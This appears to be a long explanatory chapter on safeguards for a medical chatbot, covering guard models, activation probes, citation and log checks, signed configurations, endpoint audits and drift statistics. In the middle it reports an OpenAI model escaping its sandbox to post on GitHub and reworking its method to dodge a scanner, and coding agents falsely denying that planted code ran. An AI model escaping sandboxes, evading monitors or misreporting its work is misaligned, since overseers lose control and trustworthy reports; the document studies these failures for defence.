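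OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy figures for the two models. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it judged a text correctly under all of them. The other two tests used F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
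|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are lower than accuracy on a single policy would be, because a model must get every policy right at once. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the error rate for a single policy from the 46.3% score.

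The extra training added 14 points when the model had to keep several policies apart, but less than 3 on either public set. GPT-5, a general model with no special training for the task, came close to the specialised models on the first test and did slightly better than the two open ones on ToxicChat. Prompting a good general model is therefore a reasonable option for an operator with no labelled data. However, ToxicChat consists of users' questions to a chatbot, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model checks replies.

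Reasoning takes time and computing power, so OpenAI recommends these models where an explained label matters more than speed, where a harm is new, or where developers have too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI warns that the reasoning text can contain invented content, including wording that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. If the text says a reply broke "rule 7 on infant dosing", a reviewer should check that the policy contains that rule.

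### A judge followed by a rewriter

A verdict alone can flag an unacceptable reply, but the user still needs an answer. In the design by Parziale and colleagues, the judge therefore writes instructions for another model, the rewriter. These take the form of a structured record with a verdict, the guidelines that the reply violates, the exact sentence or phrase responsible for each violation, and a short reason. The rewriter receives this record along with the current reply, the user's request and all the earlier rejected versions, so that it does not repeat wording that has already failed.

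The judge isn't given the user's request, but the rewriter is. Suppose the mother had put her daughter's weight in the request. The judge would reject "Give her 5 ml now" because the reply doesn't state the weight. The rewriter could then change it to "At 16 kg, she can have 5 ml now", which the judge would accept. The first reply broke no rule, yet correcting it would take two extra calls to a language model, one to rewrite the reply and one to judge it again. The new version is arguably better, though, since the mother can see what the dose is based on.

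If the judge must quote the offending words exactly, a simple program can confirm that they occur in the reply. This requirement suits breaches in what the reply says, but not omissions. If the assistant describes the symptoms of meningitis but fails to tell the parent to call an ambulance, the judge has no offending sentence to quote.

The operator can change the standard by editing the guidelines in the judge's prompt. Running costs depend on how often the judge objects. Parziale and colleagues tried eight combinations of models, which averaged between 1.37 and 4.03 rounds per prompt. These averages would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers selected difficult prompts. They rewrote each test prompt up to four times until Claude Haiku 4.5 judged GPT-4o mini's reply to be in breach, and they discarded the rest. Kinds of breach that Claude failed to recognise therefore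 had little chance of entering the test. The researchers also did not measure whether the final replies still answered the users' questions, and a rewriter can satisfy almost any list of prohibitions by saying very little.

*Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (Chang, 2024) proposed an earlier design that treated the standard as a range on a scale. Its adviser, DIKE, is separate from the language model whose text it corrects. In one example, the scale has seven levels, from despair through neutral to joy. GPT-4 rewrites a collection of letters at each level, and the system counts which emotions appear so that it can place a new text on the scale. An administrator sets the acceptable range, such as levels 4 to 7. If a text falls outside that range, DIKE proposes a change, an opposing model called ERIS generates counterarguments, and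 DIKE makes the edits the two agree on.

A standard set as a range is easy to change by moving its ends, but a range works only for qualities that fit on a scale. Emotional tone is also a poor guide to medical safety. A warm, hopeful reply that recommends three times the right dose would still fall within levels 4 to 7.

### Probes inside the supervised system

All of these designs send text to another model, which has to process the conversation for itself. An activation probe avoids the repeated work. As a language model generates each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that it would normally use once and discard. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a score:

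$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $W$ is the weights and $b$ is a constant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's 2025 paper, estimates how much less computation a probe needs than a separate guard model for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

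*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) ran a small test comparing probes, which read a model's own activations, with separate guard models that screened each prompt before a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered it. The three guard models had between 780 million and 8 billion parameters, and two were larger than the Llama model. Even against the smallest, one of the more elaborate probes was more than twice as fast and used 1 GB less memory. The test covered only prompts, but a probe also saves computation on replies because the supervised system computes the activations anyway.

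Training a probe to score unfinished replies raises a problem. Suppose two training replies both begin, "For a child of that weight, the usual dose is", and one ends with the correct number while the other ends with ten times as much. The first has the label "harmless" and the second "harmful". Ordinary training would push the score for their shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in the opening is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in a reply a different weight in training:

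$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's logit averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not stop a reply, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. With $\tau = 1$, a position with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. In the harmful reply, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the wrong number a high one. In the harmless reply, any confident alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily. This matches how the probe will be used, since a single alarm ends the reply.

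On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get forbidden information, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers, which would matter to a health service. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their logits worked better than either alone.

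A probe has access to whatever the supervised system has processed, including the mother's earlier messages, without having to process it again. But it needs access to the model's activations, which a health service that rents its model through a supplier's interface usually doesn't have. The service would therefore depend on the supplier to build the probe. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, and an update to that model can make the probe useless until somebody retrains it. Changing the standard also requires retraining on new labels, as with any guard model. Because the probe relies on the supervised system's internal representation of the conversation, it may share that system's errors.

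### The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2026 system combines a probe with a trained classifier. Cunningham and colleagues began by replacing the two classifiers for inputs and outputs with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the user's prompt first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens, each along with the preceding conversation. A reply that looks harmless by itself can be harmful as an answer to a particular question, as "Yes, you can take both together" was from the medical assistant.

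Reading both sides with a larger model raised the cost by half. The team then reduced it by letting a cheap check screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a probe first and a prompted language model second. In Anthropic's final version the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on those exchanges uses both logits:

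$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The team measured each version's cost against the older pair of classifiers:

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
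| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which tested different classifiers on a different sample. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. The computing overhead fell much more. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, which is plausible because 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

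The 0.050% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in "shadow" mode, meaning that the classifier's decisions were recorded but not enforced. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%. At that rate, up to 50 of the medical assistant's 100,000 daily replies would be wrongly blocked, though a classifier for a service about medicines would probably make more mistakes than one that screens a general chatbot for weapons content.

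These are the best public measurements of a deployed system of this kind. Other developers take a similar approach. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen production traffic, and that openly available guard models follow the same pattern.

### How much to read at once

A governor can act sooner if it checks small pieces of text, but larger pieces provide more context. "Give her 5 ml now" is acceptable, but it would become dangerous if the reply continued, "and every hour until the fever goes". A check after each token can stop the reply at the word "hour", but the mother may already have read the words before it. A check on the complete reply includes the ending, but the text has to be held back until the check finishes.

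Neither would catch an assistant that recommends paracetamol in one message and, ten messages later, a cold remedy that also contains it. Each reply may answer its question correctly, but the danger is in taking both. The governor has to read the whole conversation to detect this. That is practical in chat because the checking model can store its work on the earlier text and reuse it when the next batch of tokens arrives.

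The choice is harder when the supervised system acts as well as writes. Suppose the health service lets its assistant manage appointments. A patient asks for one this week, but none is free. The assistant searches the calendar, opens another patient's booking, cancels it and gives the slot to the patient who asked. It has permission for each of these actions, so a governor that checks them one at a time would allow them all.

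OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work on a task for hours or days and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them from outside systems, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for submitting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result on GitHub.

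In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then changed its method to avoid detection. The scanner checked actions one at a time, and OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. Batzorig and colleagues made much the same criticism of ethical governors, but OpenAI supported it with logs from a real system.

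OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction set by the user or OpenAI. When it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work may continue. A false alarm is less disruptive than in chat because the user can resume the session instead of losing the answer. But the user has to work out what the model was doing, possibly after hours of unattended work, so OpenAI also made the sessions easier to inspect.

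OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the misses as low severity. It published no counts, and the replays were inexact because the model did not always repeat the same behaviour. The severity ratings also deserve some doubt, because one "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running.

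The same company had earlier reviewed whole sessions with less urgency. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that examines the tools an agent used and its internal reasoning. According to IT Brief UK, the system reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns each case a category and a severity level. This gives the reviewing model the most complete evidence, but the system is an audit rather than a governor because the agent's actions have already taken effect. If the medical assistant had cancelled the wrong patient's appointment, staff would have to restore the booking and explain a delay of up to half an hour.

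Reading long sequences takes a lot of compute, even for a large developer. In September 2026 OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that involves operating tools, and acknowledged a "significant compute cost". A smaller operator could read whole sessions only when the assistant can change something, such as a booking or a prescription, and check ordinary answers one exchange at a time.

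## Checking consistency and authenticity

Two of the integrity checks involve no moral judgement. One tests whether a reply agrees with its sources and the log, and the other tests whether it came from the approved model. Both checks require evidence from outside the reply.

### Does the source support the reply?

Suppose the assistant writes, "She can have 5 ml every four hours," and cites a leaflet. The governor has to check that the leaflet exists and that it supports the sentence. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) separates these checks because a real document may not support the claim it is cited for.

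Checking that a cited document exists takes some judgement, because a genuine reference may contain a misspelt name or the wrong year. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested several models on 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the largest share of the fakes but also flagged many genuine references. A health service could avoid most of these difficulties by letting its assistant cite only from a numbered list of leaflets.

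The governor checks support by retrieving the relevant passage and using a language-model judge to compare it with the sentence. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition for citation checkers, lists four possible labels: supported, overstated, on the same topic without the claimed evidence, and irrelevant. If the leaflet says "every four to six hours, at most four times a day", the assistant's sentence overstates it because a parent who followed it could give six doses in a day, an error the judge would miss if it looked only for matching numbers.

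Judge models are better at telling whether a source is relevant to a claim than whether it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models, and the best F1 score was 0.908 for relevance but 0.750 for support. The lowest support score was 0.649, and the margins of error overlapped too much to rank the models. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18.4% of citations supporting their claims. If the top judge's precision and recall on support were equal, it rejected a quarter of the sound citations and approved about 6% of the unsound ones. For an assistant that usually cites its leaflets correctly, wrongly rejected replies would be more common than wrongly approved ones.

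According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, a majority vote among several judges does not solve this. Each judge has its own threshold for what counts as support, and a vote cannot show which threshold is right. The operator needs to test the judges on citations with known answers. For doses, an ordinary program can do some of the checking. If a reply gives a dose of 15 ml and the leaflet never mentions that amount, the governor can hold the reply without consulting a judge.

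### Does the answer match the reasoning and the log?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A governor that can read this reasoning can use a judge to check whether the answer follows from it, which would catch an assistant that works out a dose of 5 ml and then writes 15 ml. But an answer that matches the reasoning is only weak evidence that the reasoning is honest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that unfaithful reasoning leaves out what drove the answer. If an assistant recommends a brand because its instructions mention that brand first, but gives only medical reasons, the reply passes because the answer and the reasoning agree. Further training can also make the written reasoning less informative.

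A log is better evidence, provided that software outside the assistant writes it. When the assistant tells a patient, "I've booked you in for Tuesday," the governor can look for a successful booking in the log. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the failure with two values. $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the record shows that the system completed the task as required, and $\phi_{\text{report}}$ is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

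$$\phi_{\text{report}} > \phi_{\text{exec}}$$

The definition covers honest mistakes as well as lies, which suits a governor, since the patient has no appointment in either case.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why the log has to be independent. Coding agents worked in an environment where a planted file could load in place of a genuine software component. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of them, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. A governor that searched the reports for any mention of the issue would have passed those three. Inspecting the files at the end could also have misled it, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the planted code's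 marker.

False reports are common among coding agents' failures. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a survey of 20,574 coding sessions in which 22.58% of the misaligned episodes were inaccurate self-reports. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", so the log has to cover any helper programs the main system directs.

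*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier advice to tie each status report to the commands that ran, the files that changed and a check of the resulting state. It adds that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeded, so a governor should check each claim separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Neither point shows how many false reports a governor would catch. A governor should make almost no errors when looking up a booking in a database, but it is less certain to recognise that "You're all set for Tuesday" claims a booking was made.

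### Hashes and signatures

To check authenticity, the operator first needs a precise record of what it approved. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one comma in the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The health service can compute hashes for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the system prompt (its standing instructions), and settings such as the amount of randomness allowed in replies.

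A list of hashes is useful only if an intruder cannot replace the list as well. The person who approves the configuration therefore signs the list with a private key. The governor holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Each time the assistant starts or reloads its instructions, the governor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list and blocks all replies if anything differs.

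Checking the hash of a model's weights works when the service runs the model itself, but a supplier running the model on its own computers could send the correct hash and use different weights. As a remedy, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can verify the software running inside them. The supplier has to install these. There are also mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that one such proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, too long for someone waiting for an answer.

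### Testing a rented model from outside

A customer who can only send questions and read replies has to rely on statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the supplier's endpoint, the address where it serves the model, and to a trusted copy, and collects several replies from each. For two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where they have the same character or token:

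$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

It then compares the average similarity within each set of replies with the average similarity between the sets. With $P$ for the trusted copy and $Q$ for the endpoint,

$$D = \overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ}$$

If the same model wrote both sets, $D$ is zero on average. Suppose the trusted replies agree with one another at 12 positions on average, the endpoint's replies agree at 20, and replies from different sets agree at 10. Then $D = 12 + 20 - 20 = 12$. To test whether chance could explain this, a program shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often $D$ is at least 12.

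Gao and colleagues set the test's false alarm rate at 5%. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. They then audited 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

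Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. When asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, one of them named St. Martin's Press and the year 1988 in all three published samples, while the reference model's replies varied. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no supplier learned of the results before publication.

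Dishonest suppliers are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that asking a model for its name is useless against substitution, because a hidden instruction can change the answer. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than chance at telling models from their own quantised versions. Even the test from Gao and colleagues had a power below 20% on smaller quantised models, far below the median in the original paper, which covered a mix of models and alterations. A supplier can also mix genuine replies with substitutes, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

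As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply per prompt from the supplier and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the supplier's reply among the copy's by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the supplier and the copy run the same model, every rank is equally likely. Requesting only one reply per prompt should also make the audit harder for the supplier to detect.

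Some suppliers return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. Chauvin and colleagues use these to detect changes very cheaply. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. For each of the $n$ candidate tokens, they average the log probability in each period, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and compute

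$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

A test on 290 slightly altered models measured how often each method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one. On this measure, random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
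| Test from Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the advantage over the quiz is mainly its cost.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No supplier confirmed any of them. Two did not answer, and two said they could not share details. The method also needs suppliers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes this requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts that leave the model so evenly balanced between tokens that a tiny change to the model shifts its output. This approach costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that reads only text.

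Confirming that a model is the approved one requires a trusted copy or another reference, because detecting a change does not establish that the earlier model was approved. A substituted model can perform much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that a reseller may pass one day and serve a different model the next.

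### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's code review.

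A signature check on the system prompt would have stopped this change before the first altered reply, provided that only the reviewers held the signing keys. The software that serves the bot would have found no valid signature for the new text and refused to load it. xAI did not explain how the change got past review. If the company's release software automatically signed every prompt it received, the altered prompt would have had a valid signature too.

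The other authenticity checks would have been less useful. A hash of the weights would have matched, assuming that only the prompt had changed. A statistical test through xAI's developer API would probably have found nothing, because the altered prompt belonged to the bot on X. A relevance judge might have stopped individual replies, since attacks on farmers have nothing to do with a question about business software.

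xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes, to staff a monitoring team around the clock and to publish Grok's prompts. Visible prompts had already helped once. In February 2025, users spotted an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation.

But a published prompt may not be the one in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". According to an explanation posted on Grok's account, the cause was several lines in its instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The independent researcher Simon Willison found that this text had never appeared in xAI's published prompts, and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

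The July failure also shows that a signature proves only that somebody approved a configuration, which they may have tested badly or not at all. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI attributed the failure to an update that introduced outdated code, not to tampering. If xAI had approved and signed that update, every signature would have been valid while the bot posted pro-Nazi rhetoric.

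### Protecting the governor's own rules

An attacker who can change the governor does not need to change the supervised system. Arkin's laboratory considered this risk in 2009. Its governor kept the laws of war in long-term memory and the orders for each mission in short-term memory, and it required "two-key permission" for any change to the permanent rules. The laboratory's paper does not describe the mechanism, but the term suggests that two people have to agree. If xAI had applied the same rule to Grok's prompt, one employee could not have changed it alone.

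The two keys protected only the permanent rules. The required certainty about a target's identity was set separately for each mission, so someone could have exposed more people to attack by lowering it, without changing those rules. Governors for language models have the same weakness. A classifier's score never reaches 1, so raising the threshold to 1 disables the governor even though the hash of its weights still matches. The signed record therefore has to include the threshold and, if the governor judges outputs against a written policy, the policy too.

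Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* how small a harmful change can be. They placed two 60-cm-tall humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons on the floor. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which was which. The other robot knew and, like the robot with the consequence engine, simulated the results of its possible actions. It could do nothing, or walk or point to either button.

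The robot scored each outcome for the human and for itself with

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. A human who ended up on the wrong button scored 0.08, and one who ended up a metre away scored almost 1. The three experiments used the same program except for the line that turned these scores into a decision:

| Robot | Value it maximised | What it did |
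|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_{\text{human}}$ | Pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q_{\text{robot}}$ | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | $-q_{\text{human}}$ | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The ethical and aggressive robots differed by a minus sign. They predicted the human's actions equally well, but the aggressive robot used its prediction to cause a loss from which it gained nothing. The human's stand-in was programmed to follow the robot's advice, so the experiments do not show how easily such a robot would mislead a real person.

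Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. That seems too strong, because a company with no interest in ethics could develop the same ability to predict people just to make its robot competitive. But their results show that the line of code that evaluates the predictions needs at least as much protection as the rest of the program.

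Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could authenticate its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. This would catch the minus sign if an outsider had added it. But they doubt that the check would stop determined hackers or designers, and a manufacturer that controls the code could remove the check or sign the aggressive version itself. They therefore call for regulation and legislation.

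The harder choice for the health service is how much delay to accept. If two people have to approve every change, the service may take longer to stop its assistant from recommending a recalled medicine. It could let one pharmacist add a prohibition immediately and require a second person's approval to remove one. But a single employee could then prohibit the assistant from telling parents to call an ambulance.

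## Detecting drift in live traffic

A correctly signed update can still cause drift, such as a drop from 30% to 20% in the share of chest-pain replies that recommend a doctor. The governor already scores every reply, so the operator can use those scores to look for such a change.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats drift detection as change-point detection, the branch of statistics for detecting when a process has changed. The operator picks a reference period in which the system behaved acceptably and a statistic that summarises each day's outputs. An alarm rule sets how far the statistic may move before somebody investigates. Xie's paper is a discussion without experiments, but the methods it recommends are old and well understood.

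### Adding up small excesses

The simplest statistic is the number of replies the governor flags each day. With the error rates assumed earlier, the governor flags 95 breaches and 999 acceptable replies on an average day, or 1,094 in all. If breaches double, the average rises to about 1,188. From chance alone, a daily count of this size has a standard deviation of about its square root, 33, so the rise of 94 is nearly three standard deviations.

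An operator could wait for a day that is clearly too high, but this wastes the evidence from days that are only slightly high. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - m - k)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the number of flags on day $t$, and $m$ is the daily average in the reference period. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each day makes $S$ tend to fall when nothing has changed. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $S$ from falling below zero during a run of quiet days, which would hide a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a limit $h$.

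Bourazas (2026) explains in the university lecture *Statistical Process Control* that the best $k$ is half the rise the operator wants to detect, so $k$ is 47 here. The limit $h$ depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. For one in 1,000 days, the lecture's tables give an $h$ of about 60 flags. Suppose breaches double and the next two days bring 1,175 and 1,182 flags. The sum rises to 34 on the first day and 75 on the second, which triggers the alarm, although neither day's count is three standard deviations above average.

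A smaller service with 10,000 replies a day has to wait much longer. These figures follow from the lecture's tables and formulas:

| | 100,000 replies a day | 10,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average flags a day ($m$) | 1,094 | 109 |
| Standard deviation | 33 | 10.5 |
| Extra flags if breaches double | 94 | 9.4 |
| Allowance ($k$) | 47 | 4.7 |
| Limit ($h$) | about 60 | about 58 |
| Average days to an alarm | about 2 | about 12 |

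The longer wait at the small service does limited harm because extra breaches get through less often there. A governor with a miss rate of 5% lets through five extra breaches a day at the large service and one every two days at the small one. Before the alarm, about nine extra breaches reach the public from the large service and six from the small one.

The small service also benefits more from the cumulative sum (CUSUM). *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares a typical CUSUM with a simple rule that signals when a single value is three standard deviations from the average. For a shift of one standard deviation, close to the small service's 0.9, the CUSUM takes 10.4 periods on average to detect the change, and the simple rule takes 43.9. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple rule is slightly faster, at 2.0 periods against 2.6.

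All of this assumes that $m$ is right. If the small service estimates it from a single week, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 flags, nearly as large as the allowance $k$. An estimate that is 4 too low almost cancels $k$ and makes false alarms frequent. A month of data halves the error. The operator should also express $m$ as a share of the day's replies, because a day with 10% more traffic would produce about 1,203 flags with no change in behaviour.

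The calculation also treats the days as independent, but they rarely are. A wave of hay fever lasts for weeks and brings the same kinds of questions every day. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each day's deviation carries over to the next. A chart designed for one false alarm every 200 periods then produces one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from the previous days and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

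### Comparing two windows of text

Flags can't reveal a change that breaks no rule. The operator would quickly notice the change in the chest-pain replies by counting how many recommend seeing a doctor. With 500 chest-pain replies a day, the daily count would drop from about 150 to 100, or roughly five standard deviations. But the operator would have to think of counting these recommendations before the change happened.

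A broader approach compares everything in a recent window with everything in a reference window. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial monitoring tools for language models have settled on two statistics. For continuous scores they use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the shares of scores below any given value in the two windows. For categories they use the population stability index,

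$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of replies in category $i$ in the recent and reference windows.

Neither method suits the medical assistant very well. With 100,000 scores in each window, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A harmless change in tone could easily produce a gap that large, but a doubling of breaches would normally go undetected because it affects only 0.1% of replies. For the chest-pain replies, the stability index is only about 0.05 even though a third of the recommendations to see a doctor have disappeared, and a common rule of thumb is to ignore anything below 0.1.

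Other tests compare the text itself. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The operator can measure the distance between the average lists in the two windows, or train a classifier to tell old replies from new ones. If the classifier beats chance on replies it did not see in training, the two windows differ. The operator doesn't have to guess in advance what will change, but these tests also mainly reflect common replies, so one additional harmful reply in every thousand barely moves an average.

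### Checking every day without crying wolf

A test with a 5% false alarm rate per run gives a false alarm about every 20 days if the operator runs it daily on fresh data and nothing changes. The CUSUM avoids this because its designer chooses the alarm threshold $h$ for continuous use, but choosing $h$ requires knowing how the statistic varies when nothing is wrong. No table of thresholds exists for a classifier that keeps learning from the latest replies.

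Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, solve this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. Before each reply arrives, a program uses the earlier ones to guess how replies might have changed, and expresses the guess as a scoring function $f_t$ that should give high values to changed replies. When reply $X_t$ arrives, the bet pays the difference between its score and the average score of a fixed calibration set of older replies:

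$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \overline{f_t}$$

The total winnings follow the rule

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is small enough that no single bet can lose everything. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $M = 9$, a payoff of 0.4 raises the total to 12, and a payoff of −0.4 lowers it to 8.

If nothing has changed, the payoffs average zero however the program bets, even if it changes its guess after every reply. The total then grows on average by only the one new unit staked on each reply, so an alarm limit of 1,000 is guaranteed to take at least 1,000 replies to reach on average. Strictly, this guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

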